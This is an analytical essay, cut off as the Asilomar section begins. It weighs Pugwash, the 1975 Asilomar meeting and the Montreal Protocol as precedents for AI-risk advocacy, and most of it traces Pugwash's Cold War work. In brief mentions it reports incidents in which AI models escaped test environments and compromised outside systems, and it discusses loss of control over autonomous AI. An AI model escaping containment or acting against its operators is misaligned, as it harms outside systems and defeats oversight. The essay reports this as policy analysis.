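# Pugwash, Asilomar and the Montreal Protocol as precedents for AI risk advocacy under hostile governments

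## What are the three precedents, and why do AI scientists invoke them?

The Pugwash conferences on nuclear weapons, the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer are three cases in which scientists warned of a grave danger from a technology and governments later adopted rules for it. Researchers who fear a catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) often cite them as evidence that such warnings can work. The comparison has become more pressing since 2025 because the government of the US, whose companies lead the field, has mostly opposed international regulation of AI while these researchers make their case in open letters, expert reports and international forums. How much these cases can guide them depends on what the earlier scientists changed and what kind of opposition they faced.

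### The three cases

In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell published a manifesto warning that nuclear weapons threatened the survival of mankind. Albert Einstein had signed it shortly before his death. The manifesto asked governments to settle their disputes peacefully and scientists from East and West to meet and assess the danger. The first meeting took place in 1957 in the Nova Scotia village of Pugwash, with 22 scientists from ten countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, according to Slaughter and Chehadé in *AI’s Pugwash Moment*. Later meetings kept the village's name. Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, credits them with influencing the Partial Test Ban Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the conventions on chemical and biological weapons. The Pugwash organisation won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

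In the early 1970s, biologists developed a way to splice together DNA from different organisms, producing recombinant DNA. Some who used the method feared that an altered microbe might escape and cause disease. In 1974 a group led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues everywhere to observe a moratorium on certain experiments until they could judge the risk. In February 1975, participants in an international meeting at the Asilomar conference centre in California decided that the research should continue, with stricter containment for riskier work. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a paper on AI regulation, quotes Berg's recollection that this decision became the basis of the official US guidelines of July 1976, and that researchers reported no harm to public health in the 33 years after the meeting.

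The ozone case also began in 1974, when the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) would rise into the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. These gases were then common in spray cans and refrigerators, and Molina and Rowland called for an end to their release. British researchers reported a deep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica in 1985, and in September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to cut production in stages. Later amendments turned the cuts into a phase-out, and every UN member state has joined the protocol.

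### Who cites them, and for what

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that much of their use of the analogy does not depend on a close likeness. Critics of such comparisons usually object that AI is too unlike the older technology because it has uses all over the economy, private companies build it, and software is hard to detect. But researchers also use the analogy to borrow concepts, learn from policies that failed, or show that an ambitious proposal deserves a hearing. AI scientists often use Pugwash, Asilomar and Montreal in this last way, which is useful for showing that something is possible but gives little guidance on how to bring it about.

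Pugwash serves mainly as a model for meetings. In 2023, Slaughter and Chehadé called for a "new Pugwash Movement" on AI to connect the people and institutions already working on the problem, because they thought there were plenty of draft frameworks. That October, scientists from China, North America and Europe held the first International Dialogue on AI Safety. *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), a release from the Berkeley research centre CHAI, reports that the conveners were Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University. It places the meeting at Ditchley Park in England, though Gardels places it at Bletchley Park. When the group met again in Beijing in March 2024, it issued a statement recalling that in the Cold War "international scientific and governmental co-ordination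 helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe", Silicon UK reported.

Others make less use of the Pugwash example. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) argues at length that AI researchers should take a leading role in arms control research, and mentions Pugwash in one sentence as a famous case of scientists doing their part. Catholic Culture's *Nobel laureates, Catholic prelates adopt Rome Declaration* (2026) reports that in July 2026 some 200 Nobel laureates, AI experts, former heads of state and Catholic prelates adopted a declaration in Rome against AI in nuclear weapons. The physicist David Gross, quoted in *Dringende Warnung aus Castel Gandolfo* (Böhm, 2026), used the best-known line of the 1955 manifesto there: remember your humanity, and forget the rest.

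Gardels offers a reason why the nuclear precedent appeals to AI scientists in particular. He argues that in both fields, the people who first developed the technology came to fear it most, while others scaled it up for power or profit, and that only disinterested scientists with inside knowledge have the moral authority to correct this. The description fits Bengio better than the movement as a whole, which includes scientists employed by AI companies. Signatories of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, an appeal launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, include the chief scientist of OpenAI and a principal scientist at Google DeepMind.

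Asilomar's admirers draw different lessons from it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt to progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The commentary on its article restricting research offers Asilomar as evidence that scientists may accept prohibitions voluntarily. The biologists did rule out some experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms. But their list was short and self-imposed, and the rest of the field went on working. The draft treaty would have states forbid or control any research that materially advances towards superintelligence, including the design of better AI chips, possibly for decades. A scientist could easily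 have accepted the biologists' limits and still refuse the treaty's.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same meeting, that risky research can flourish under controls. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) cites Asilomar to argue that society may restrict the spread of dangerous findings. Asilomar is a poor fit because the biologists restricted experiments, not publication. The paper's other example, the 2011 dispute over H5N1 bird flu experiments, fits better.

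The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, held its own conference at Asilomar in January 2017. The institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) says the purpose was to discern the AI community's shared vision, "should it exist", for the technology. The participants produced 23 principles but did not stop any experiments, so the conference drew mostly on the location and spirit of the 1975 meeting.

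The Montreal Protocol is the most common answer to the objection that a global ban could never happen. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which asks governments to agree on prohibited uses and behaviours of AI by the end of 2026, cites it among several treaties as evidence that binding rules are achievable. Scher and colleagues use it to make a narrower legal point. After the US ratified the Protocol, Congress amended the Clean Air Act to bind private industry, and it would have to legislate for AI companies too. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) uses the example only to show that a treaty is not a crazy idea. He points out that the market for CFCs was worth about $10 billion, whereas Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, had a stock market value of $4 trillion. The comparison is rough because market size and share value are different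 measures, but the economic stakes in AI are clearly larger. Campaigners also began citing the Protocol's success before they had an agreed explanation of it. *AI Red Lines*, a research agenda from November 2025, still lists the question of which initial conditions the Protocol needed as open.

### How scientists reach governments

The political scientist Peter Haas used "epistemic community" for a network of experts who share beliefs about what causes a problem and aims about what to do, and whose knowledge officials rely on. The last condition is the most demanding. A thousand professors who sign a letter are not an epistemic community in this sense if officials don't consult them when making decisions. Fujimoto and Benz would widen the membership to include military strategists, diplomats and, more surprisingly, AI models.

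A Track II dialogue is a series of unofficial talks between well-placed people from rival states, who speak for themselves and report back to officials. Pugwash is the classic case, and the International Dialogues on AI Safety are an attempt at the same thing. Because the participants cannot commit their governments, they can try out ideas that diplomats could not safely raise.

A scientific assessment, by contrast, is a report that experts write together for governments on what is known, how certain it is, and what is in dispute. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) describes an early one for AI, an interim report that Bengio led for the Seoul summit of May 2024, with contributions from scientists in 30 countries, including China and Saudi Arabia. In July 2026 a UN panel of 40 experts published another. dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First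 Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks* says the panel warned that reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous AI systems are lacking.

That warning concerns loss of control, where AI systems act against their operators' intentions and are hard to stop. It differs from misuse, where the system does what a malicious person wants. Much of the advocacy targets frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train the most capable AI models. Pugwash had no real counterpart to these companies because governments built and owned nuclear weapons.

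### A measure of leverage

Citing these precedents does not show how much the scientists mattered in the original cases. Judging that requires measuring their leverage, which is the ability of people without formal power to change what governments or firms would otherwise do. Leverage can be broken into four steps.

1. Access: officials meet the scientists or read what they send.
2. A place on the agenda: a government or international body takes the matter up as business of its own.
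3. Words in a rule: a treaty, law or official guideline contains something the scientists asked for.
4. Changed behaviour: a laboratory, factory or army acts differently as a result.

AI scientists have had plenty of access to officials and diplomats. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* reports that they presented their proposal to senior Chinese officials on the second day of their Beijing meeting, and that the officials expressed enthusiasm. *Global Call for AI Red Lines* reports contact with diplomats from over twenty countries and six workshops in six months. But governments can easily grant access, and officials can express enthusiasm, without committing to anything.

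The steps need not come in order. The biologists changed their behaviour in 1974, two years before the official guidelines. A text can also exist without binding anyone. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord on safety that has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*.

Each step needs an estimate of what would have happened without the scientists' involvement. Officials like to meet people who already agree with them, and a meeting that confirms a minister's plans has changed nothing. An item may reach the agenda because of an accident. The recent incidents that CNA describes, in which AI models got out of their test environments and compromised outside systems, would have drawn some official attention without any open letter. Wording that matches the scientists' request may be what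 the negotiators already wanted. A firm that seems to change its behaviour because of a rule may already have been dropping the product for commercial reasons.

Gardels counts the Non-Proliferation Treaty among the achievements of Pugwash. Hatz, however, relays an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a common interest in keeping the bomb from everyone else. If that is right, the treaty might well have come without Pugwash, though perhaps later or in a worse form. The two accounts are compatible, but they imply that Pugwash had very different amounts of influence, and a list of treaties credited to it doesn't show how much it had.

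Claims about the AI dialogues have the same gap. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* quotes a claim that many governments, including China's, have drawn on the dialogues' statements when making policy. That would be leverage if someone could show that a passage in a rule would have read differently without those statements. Citation alone is weaker evidence, because governments also cite experts to justify decisions they have already made.

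### Three kinds of official pressure

"Hostile government" covers quite different situations in the three cases. In the 1950s, scientists risked being persecuted as disloyal. The US State Department refused the chemist Linus Pauling a passport in 1952, and two years later the Atomic Energy Commission revoked the physicist Robert Oppenheimer's security clearance. This kind of pressure targeted individuals, and scientists who wanted to talk to Soviet colleagues had to consider that risk.

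The chemists in the ozone campaign wanted a new rule from the Reagan administration, which had taken office in 1981 promising business fewer rules. They faced opposition to regulation rather than doubts about their loyalty.

The biologists of the 1970s faced the threat of regulation. If they did not deal with the hazard, legislators might, and more harshly. Katja Grace's case study of the Asilomar conference treats the risks of legal liability and future legislative control separately. Unlike persecution and deregulation, this pressure pushed scientists towards caution.

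It also separates the biologists, who wanted to avoid legislation, from most AI advocates today, who want it. An October 2025 statement, quoted in Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*, asks for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and strong public support. (Stuart Russell, who signed, said it was not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense, only a demand for adequate safety measures.) In October 2026, CNA reports, around 400 scientists asked for an international body to oversee advanced AI, arguing that voluntary commitments are not enough. The biologists were offering voluntary commitments in 1975, and the prospect of a law helped make that offer attractive to their colleagues. A frontier developer that expects no law has much less incentive to make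 such an offer. Asilomar is therefore better evidence of how a profession tries to avoid legislation than of how advocates can obtain it.

Of the three, deregulation looks most like what AI scientists have faced in Washington. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* judged in September 2025 that the appeal was unlikely to change much, largely because of American opposition, and quoted the administration's complaint about "burdensome regulations". The opposition is not uniform, though. In October 2026, according to CNA, the same administration lifted its block on US companies giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models for safety tests.

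## How did the Pugwash scientists work under Cold War governments, and what did they change?

### From Castle Bravo to Nova Scotia

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, in the Marshall Islands. The explosion was much larger than its designers expected, and radioactive ash fell on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, in waters that were supposed to be safe. One of the men died. Until then, the superpowers had moved from atomic to hydrogen bombs quickly and in secret (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018, *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*). Now newspapers around the world wrote about fallout, and scientists publicly challenged officials who called it nearly harmless. Physicists who had failed to win international control of the bomb in 1945 and 1946 had another chance to argue for it.

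Bertrand Russell, who was firmly anti-communist, wrote the Russell-Einstein Manifesto in close cooperation with Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a French physicist and Communist. Joliot-Curie was acting president of the Communist-led World Federation of Scientific Workers. Besides these two and Einstein, the signatories were the physicists Max Born, Percy Bridgman, Leopold Infeld, Cecil Powell, Joseph Rotblat and Hideki Yukawa, the geneticist Hermann Muller and the chemist Linus Pauling. Nine of the eleven already held Nobel Prizes. No Soviet scientist signed, and the only signatory from the Eastern bloc was Infeld, a Pole.

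The political mix was deliberate. Western readers would have dismissed a statement from Joliot-Curie's circle as Soviet peace propaganda, and a statement from Russell's friends alone would have been a poor way to invite Russians to a meeting. Russell also insisted that the meeting have no link to any existing organisation, including Joliot-Curie's federation.

Russell read out the manifesto, which had eleven signatories, to a hall full of reporters in London on 9 July 1955. Some were hostile at first, but many papers put the story on their front pages. Rotblat later recalled that the manifesto "touched a chord with the public". It probably did, but the Castle Bravo test had already frightened people, and nobody can say how much of the alarm in the following years came from the manifesto rather than the fallout. There is no sign that any government dropped or delayed a weapon because of the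 manifesto. Its lasting effect came from its request that scientists "assemble in conference" to discuss the danger.

That conference took two years to arrange. Jawaharlal Nehru, the Indian prime minister, offered to host it in Delhi, but the Suez Crisis of 1956 ended that plan. The shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis offered to pay for a meeting in Monaco, but the organisers turned him down. They then accepted an offer that Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-American steel magnate, had made four days after the manifesto came out. Eaton paid for the 22 scientists to meet in July 1957 on his estate at Pugwash, the village where he was born. The scientists set out to influence governments, keep scientists in touch with each other, and educate the public.

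### How a meeting worked

A small Continuing Committee, at first three Britons, an American and a Russian, decided whom to invite to the Pugwash conferences, often on a colleague's personal recommendation. Kraft and Sachse (2020), in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, stress how elitist this was. There was no membership to apply for, and an invitation one year did not guarantee another. The American and British organisers tried to include Western scientists from both left and right. They particularly wanted people with ties to the political establishment, because such guests knew officials at home and made the group look less like dissidents.

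Participants came to Pugwash meetings as private individuals, "representing nobody but ourselves", as Rotblat put it in 1962. Pugwash still convenes people in their "personal capacities". As in any Track II dialogue, attending as individuals left participants free to admit that the other side had a point or to try out a compromise.

The sessions were closed, and participants expected that outsiders would not hear who had said what. Eaton, who liked publicity, complained in 1966 that the organisers kept the press away on the pretence that great scientists would not talk frankly if newspapers reported their remarks, though that reason seems sound. The organisers did publish agreed statements, such as the Vienna Declaration of 1958. The proceedings were not available to the general public, but the organisers sent about 850 free copies to participants, heads of state and other interested people.

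From 1961 the conferences regularly included working groups, where specialists dealt with one problem at a time. The 1963 conference in Dubrovnik, for example, had 64 participants from 24 countries, including 13 Americans and 11 Soviets (Pugwash newsletter, 1963). They split into five groups. A small group of specialists, such as seismologists, can write a proposal together, which is harder in a full meeting where people mostly make speeches.

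Finally, the participants reported back at home. This step matters most for leverage and is the hardest to document. The best-known case is Jerome Wiesner, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who attended the Moscow conference of 1960. He told the State Department directly that the Soviets were willing to work with the incoming president, John F. Kennedy, on a nuclear test ban. Weeks later he became Kennedy's science adviser.

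The organisers justified all this by claiming that scientists share a common language and can put national loyalty aside for the sake of discussion. Kraft and Sachse call these claims myths that were "indispensable to the Pugwash project", and add that the leaders knew it. In practice, the delegates postured along national lines at every meeting. But people who keep hearing that they are impartial may behave a little more impartially, and a Soviet physicist needed a respectable reason to meet with Americans.

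### Suspicion in Washington and control in Moscow

Pauling's troubles show what an American scientist risked. The State Department refused him a passport early in 1952, gave him a limited one that summer, and refused him again in 1954 for a trip to India. It relented later that year so that he could collect his Nobel Prize in Stockholm. In January 1958 he presented the United Nations with a petition against nuclear testing from more than 9,000 scientists. The Senate Internal Security Subcommittee ordered him in June 1960 to name those who had helped him gather signatures, and he refused. The Press' *Pro-Soviet Bias* (1961) reported that the senators' investigators accused him in March 1961 of "consistent pro-Soviet bias". He kept campaigning, and by December 1961 he was in Moscow. In a letter held by Oregon State University (1961), he urged the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev to invite American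 and British seismologists to work with Soviet colleagues.

Visas were another obstacle. American hosts invited Michel Magat, a French scientist, to speak in Vermont in 1958, but US officials delayed his visa until it was too late to travel, according to the historian Paul Rubinson's chapter in Kraft and Sachse's *Science, (Anti-)Communism and Diplomacy* (2020). Magat suspected that the officials remembered his "pacifist activities", and he asked whether Pugwash should meet in the United States at all. Pugwash met there in 1961 and then not again until 1970.

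In 1961 the subcommittee examined Pugwash itself in a 139-page staff analysis. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) newsletter printed the analysis's fifteen conclusions. The investigators claimed that people with a record of supporting Communist causes had helped start the conferences, that a Soviet sympathiser had paid for them, and that the Soviet delegates were disciplined party members with far more political experience than the Americans. They added that most of the Americans had no clear idea of what they were dealing with.

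Some of this was accurate. The Soviet Academy of Sciences, which answered to the party, did choose the Soviet delegates. Joliot-Curie was a Communist and Eaton openly admired the Soviet Union. The full proceedings had gone to Khrushchev but not to the American public. The inference that the Americans were dupes is weaker. Rubinson notes that Senator Thomas Dodd, who led the attack, drew his evidence from favourable articles about Pugwash in left-wing papers, which show only that the left liked the conferences. If Soviet delegates steered American scientists towards Soviet policy, it should be possible to identify an American position that changed as a result, but the printed conclusions do not include one.

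The investigators did not consider that the Soviet state's control over its delegation could also be useful, because the party might later listen to the academicians it trusted enough to send. A Soviet scientist who attended without permission could have spoken freely but would have had nobody to report to. Nor did the academicians always act only as the party's instruments. Fabian Lüscher, writing in the same volume as Rubinson, finds that they managed to stay loyal both to the party and to the community of scientists.

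The conferences survived partly because the organisers stopped relying on their patron, Eaton, who received the Lenin Peace Prize in 1960 and was becoming a liability. The Continuing Committee raised most of the money for its 1958 meeting in Austria elsewhere, asked him only for secretarial help in 1959, and declined even that for Moscow, as the committee explained in a statement in the FAS newsletter. But independence from Eaton gave governments another way to monitor the conferences, because the host country's national academy usually paid for them during the 1960s. In 1967 the organisers were short of money again and asked Eaton for $10,000.

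They were also lucky that Kennedy was elected. He valued scientific advice and brought Wiesner into the White House, so his administration already knew the American group when the Senate analysis appeared in 1961. Rubinson finds that the analysis had no immediate effect on the group. Conservative senators repeated the charges in 1963, and the Senate Internal Security Subcommittee's *Pugwash Conferences Revisited* (1964) returned to Soviet attempts to influence the meetings.

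Before the Pugwash conference in Dubrovnik, the British Foreign Office asked whether the Americans planned to plant official views there. Washington's reply was relaxed, but even the Kennedy administration, the friendliest US government Pugwash ever had, hoped that the scientists would drop disarmament in favour of "non-controversial subjects" such as aid to poorer countries.

### The black boxes and the test ban

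A September 1962 proposal for checking a ban on nuclear tests is the fullest example of what the method could produce. Negotiators had been stuck for years on how to detect cheating. A test in the air scatters radioactive debris that other countries can collect far away, but an underground test leaves mainly a tremor, and a small tremor looks much like an earthquake. Seismologists had to detect the tremor and then identify its cause, which was harder.

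Western governments wanted the right to send inspectors to suspicious sites, but the Soviet government saw inspection as spying. In August 1960 it offered three inspections a year, while the United States suggested 20, according to Time's *Test Ban Chronology*. In November 1961 the Soviet government withdrew its offer, saying that the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies". The three-power talks in Geneva broke up in January 1962 after 353 meetings.

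At the tenth Pugwash conference, in London, three American and three Soviet scientists suggested getting round this with unmanned seismic stations, which technicians would install in the earthquake zones of the country under observation. The newspapers called the stations black boxes. The recording equipment would be sealed to expose tampering, and according to FAS, an international or foreign authority would oversee it and the data collection. Because the stations would be unmanned, the host country would not have foreign observers permanently on its soil.

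Data from the black boxes could replace some of the inspections that Moscow disliked. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the Soviet Union has 100 unexplained tremors a year and that one of them is a secret test. Inspectors who visit seven sites at random have a 7 per cent chance of catching it, and with three visits the chance is 3 per cent. If the boxes let seismologists explain 60 of the tremors as earthquakes, three visits among the remaining 40 give a 7.5 per cent chance, slightly better than seven visits without the boxes. Real inspectors would go to the most suspicious sites first, which improves the odds in every case.

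The idea reached heads of government within weeks. When Kennedy and his advisers discussed a letter from Khrushchev on 29 September 1962, one of them asked whether the offer included "those automatic stations" (*Meeting on the Soviet Union on 29 September 1962*, Presidential Recordings Digital Edition). Kennedy replied in *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev* that the suggestion deserved "intensive development". But his scientists thought the two or three stations Khrushchev had in mind were far too few, and that a modest number of inspections would still be necessary because the data would leave some tremors unexplained.

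In London the prime minister, Harold Macmillan, gave a similar answer. He told the Commons on 22 November 1962 that any idea that narrowed the gap deserved careful study (Hansard, 1962). But he warned that the West would need a very large number of boxes, that somebody would have to service and replace them, and that the Soviets might interfere with them, which he called "spoofing". Christopher Mayhew, the Labour member who had asked the question, argued that the boxes could meet some Soviet objections without weakening the safeguards the West needed. Macmillan did not quite deny this, but he confirmed that Britain still wanted on-site inspections.

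On 19 December, after the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that the two of them could now settle the "far simpler question" of nuclear tests. He offered a few automatic stations and again accepted two or three inspections a year. He believed an American negotiator had already said that two to four would be enough, but Kennedy insisted that the negotiator had said eight to ten. An editorial note to Kennedy's letters records that in January Khrushchev also agreed to move two of the stations to suit the president.

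After that the two sides haggled over the number of inspections. The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* reported that the Americans began at ten or twelve and came down to ten and then seven, while the Soviets stayed at three. Each side's figure was partly political. In the State Department's *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, the American negotiator complains that his Soviet counterpart, Vasily Kuznetsov, rejected any scientific basis for the number and read out a memorandum from Khrushchev that set the maximum at two or three. The American figure had fallen by several inspections in a matter of weeks, which suggests that it too reflected bargaining as well as seismology. The six scientists in London could offer a better instrument, but they could not tell Kennedy how many inspections the Senate would insist on, or Khrushchev how many his generals would tolerate.

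In the summer of 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain avoided the dispute over underground tests by agreeing to ban nuclear tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Each could watch for violations from outside the others' territory, so the treaty needed no inspectors or black boxes. Underground tests remained legal, and both superpowers continued them for nearly three decades.

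The black boxes got two steps of the way on the measure of leverage used for all three precedents. Their inventors had access, and within a month the leaders of both superpowers were writing to each other about the idea. No part of the idea entered the treaty. It may have helped bring Khrushchev back to accepting inspections, since three visits plus three stations looked like more than the three visits of 1960. But his wish to ease tensions after Cuba and his misunderstanding of the American position are each at least as good an explanation.

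The claim that Pugwash helped bring about the 1963 treaty rests mostly on Wiesner. He wrote in 1987 that his contacts with Soviet scientists had been "very important to me in my effort to achieve a nuclear test-ban", and another Kennedy official remembered him as a driving force behind the negotiations. Robert Oppenheimer went further in 1965, saying Pugwash had played an essential part. These are recollections by people who had reason to think well of the conferences. The National Security Archive, which has published 65 declassified American documents on the negotiations, lists other pressures on the US position: world opinion, the allies, the state of the Soviet weapons programme, and fear that more countries would acquire the bomb. A reasonable guess is that a treaty of this kind would have come in the 1960s anyway, and that Wiesner's contacts made Kennedy somewhat readier to believe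 he could get one.

The Senate hearings in August 1963 also show how little the Pugwash scientists' ideal of building trust had spread. Senators accused the Soviet scientists of lying to Wiesner in Moscow while their government was preparing new tests. Most senators and witnesses assumed that the Soviets would cheat. Even when defending the treaty, Secretary of State Dean Rusk said that it did not rest on "the foundation of trust".

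### Teaching Moscow to fear missile defence

The 1972 treaty limiting anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems is better evidence of the conferences' influence, because the Soviet position changed on a question that scientists had spent years arguing about. The argument against missile defence is not obvious, because shooting down an incoming missile seems harmless. Many Soviet officials saw it that way, and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, defended the idea to President Lyndon Johnson as late as June 1967.

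American arms control experts thought instead that a ban on missile defences made both countries safer. Each superpower deterred the other by being able to hit back after a surprise attack. If one had 1,000 missiles, a defence that could stop 100 would be useless against all of them, but it could stop every missile left after a surprise attack that destroyed 900. The country with the defence might be tempted to strike first in a crisis, and the other would build more missiles in response.

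Soviet participants in Pugwash did not accept this reasoning at first. In *Article Review Forum No. 852*, a set of reviews of recent research on Pugwash, Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues (2019) write that the Americans "worked hard to persuade them" that both countries should limit or ban missile defences to keep retaliation possible. By 1972 the Soviet government had signed a treaty based on that reasoning, which limited each side to two defended sites.

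It is uncertain whether the scientists caused the change. The Soviet military could have done the same calculations itself, especially after the United States decided in 1967 to deploy its own missile defence. Defences were expensive and might not work, and a country that expected to lose a race to build them had good reason to propose ending it. The argument also reached the Soviets through other channels, including a separate Soviet-American study group on disarmament. The German political scientist Bernd Kubbig, who studied both Pugwash and the study group, calls the Pugwash scientists "icebreakers". That seems about right, since Soviet delegates first heard the idea from American colleagues and their government adopted it several years later for its own reasons.

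Even on this cautious reading, the scientists had more influence in the ABM case than with the black boxes. In 1962 they offered a way to reach an agreement that both leaders already said they wanted. On missile defence they helped change what one side wanted, which took years of repeated discussion with the same people. A single letter or conference could hardly have achieved that.

### American instruments in Kazakhstan

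In 1986 another group of scientists did roughly what the six in London had proposed. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed in May with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to monitor the two countries' main nuclear test sites. By July American seismologists had instruments running in Kazakhstan, within range of the Soviet site near Semipalatinsk. The project was privately funded, and the American government was not a party to the agreement.

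The scientists had Soviet support but faced opposition from the Reagan administration, which wanted to go on testing and argued, among other things, that nobody could properly verify a complete ban. Mikhail Gorbachev had halted Soviet tests in 1985 and welcomed the chance to prove the Americans wrong. The instruments stood on Soviet soil, so the project could not have happened without his permission.

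For 25 years Western officials had said that the Soviets would never allow foreign instruments near their test sites. The presence of the instruments disproved this in a way that a report could not have, and American supporters of a test ban could cite it in Congress. In 1988 the two governments measured explosions at each other's sites in an official joint experiment. But a ban did not follow quickly. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, and the United States continued until 1992. The scientists had refuted one argument against a ban, but the administration had others, above all that it needed tests to keep its weapons reliable and to develop new ones.

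### What the historians disagree about

Scholars who find that Pugwash had real influence have mostly studied how ideas travelled and how Soviet decisions were made. The political scientist Emanuel Adler described in a 1992 article how the idea of arms control spread from a community of American experts to the Soviet Union, with Pugwash as a kind of "switchboard" connecting the two sides. He wrote it before historians had much access to Soviet files. Matthew Evangelista had that access for *Unarmed Forces* (1999), which credits Pugwash with helping to prepare both the ABM Treaty and the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. In the review forum he says he worked in the Moscow archives of the Academy of Sciences, the party's Central Committee and the Foreign Ministry.

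One document he singles out is a September 1972 report on the movement's first fifteen years by Mikhail Millionshchikov, who led the Soviet Pugwash group. It is valuable because it shows what a Soviet insider thought the conferences had achieved. But Millionshchikov also wanted the government to keep supporting the group, and he was writing four months after Moscow had signed the ABM Treaty, so he had good reason to claim some credit.

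Rubinson examines Pugwash from Washington's perspective and finds it much more constrained. He draws on the private papers of American participants (mainly at MIT and the University of Chicago), Johnson's presidential library, Senate hearings and British Foreign Office files. In these sources, organisers worry about Eaton's speeches, officials hope to steer the delegates, and access depends on who is president. Kennedy sent greetings to the conferences, but Johnson did so only once, early in 1964. When Wiesner and the biochemist Paul Doty asked for another message that September, the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, replied that Pugwash could survive without the "banality" of repeated presidential blessings.

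From one president to the next, the scientists and their method stayed much the same, but their influence in Washington shrank. This is about as close to an experiment as this history offers, although the Vietnam War complicates the comparison. The war was growing, and Pugwash statements became sharply critical of it, which would have annoyed any president who was fighting it. Still, the comparison suggests that the conferences had the most influence on a government that already wanted what they offered.

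The 2018 special issue of the *Journal of Cold War Studies* edited by Kraft, Nehring and Sachse focuses on Austria, China, Czechoslovakia, Japan, Britain and West Germany rather than the superpowers, mostly from the founding of Pugwash into the 1970s. It draws on national archives and the papers that Rotblat left in Cambridge. State control is prominent in several of these countries. The Chinese government directed its delegation to serve Chinese interests, and party control in Czechoslovakia ruled out independent participation. Lodovica Clavarino, one of the issue's reviewers, points out that scientists influenced governments and that governments also influenced the network.

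The issue's editors still think that Pugwash "arguably" changed the climate of opinion in which governments made policy, and that it may have influenced policy directly as well. They say this is hard to prove because the talks were informal and many of the files remain classified. Rubinson treats the years around the 1963 treaty as the high point of the American group's influence. So the two camps disagree less than their emphasis suggests, and part of the difference comes from studying different countries and decades.

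State archives also record government control better than they record the scientists' influence. Somebody had to approve each delegate, brief him and file a report when he returned, but an official who changed his mind after talking to a physicist over dinner may have left no record. State files will therefore tend to overstate how far governments controlled the scientists, while memoirs and anniversary reports will tend to overstate what the scientists achieved. The case for their influence on ABM policy is fairly strong because it doesn't depend on only one of these kinds of source. The Soviet position changed between the mid-1960s and 1972, and in between, American scientists had urged their Soviet colleagues to accept the position Moscow later adopted. That doesn't show that they caused the change, but it is better evidence than a list of treaties that came after the conferences.

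### The manifesto and the conferences part ways

The manifesto and the conferences had different audiences and, before long, different aims, though people often assume the manifesto had its effect through the conferences. Russell wrote for the public, while the conferences were for a few hundred specialists and the officials they knew. Most citizens never heard of them. By 1967 some 430 scientists had attended at least one.

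Even among scientists, support for Pugwash was modest. When Rotblat sent a questionnaire to Western colleagues, only a fifth answered, so he sent a second one asking the British why they had not replied. In that survey, 48 per cent were in favour of Pugwash, 27 per cent against and 25 per cent indifferent. Of those who explained their earlier silence, 17.5 per cent did not want to get involved in anything political, and a slightly larger share had lost the form. Pugwash had access to Kennedy without ever having a mass following among scientists.

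Russell soon found the conferences, in a colleague's words, "much too tame". In 1960 he founded the Committee of 100, which organised civil disobedience against nuclear weapons, and he later campaigned fiercely against the Vietnam War. By 1967, twelve years after the manifesto, he had become an embarrassment to the organisation it had inspired. That year the MIT scientist Alexander Rich worried that the bad publicity around Russell would make it harder to get letters of recommendation from influential Americans, including several senators.

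The demands had also changed. The manifesto asked governments to settle all their disputes peacefully, because any major war might now end in extinction. In the 1960s the American and Soviet participants in Pugwash took nuclear deterrence as the starting point for their talks. The Japanese delegates, from the only country that had suffered nuclear attack, objected and kept calling for the abolition of nuclear weapons. The case against missile defence, probably the most influential idea discussed at the conferences, was that each side should remain able to destroy the other.

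## How did biologists halt their own experiments in 1974, and who made the rules that followed?

The biologists who worried about recombinant DNA ran the experiments themselves, so they could stop without waiting for anyone in government to agree, whereas the Pugwash scientists could only try to persuade the people who controlled the bomb. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US agency that paid for most of the biologists' work, made the rules that followed the halt.

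### A monkey virus in a gut bacterium

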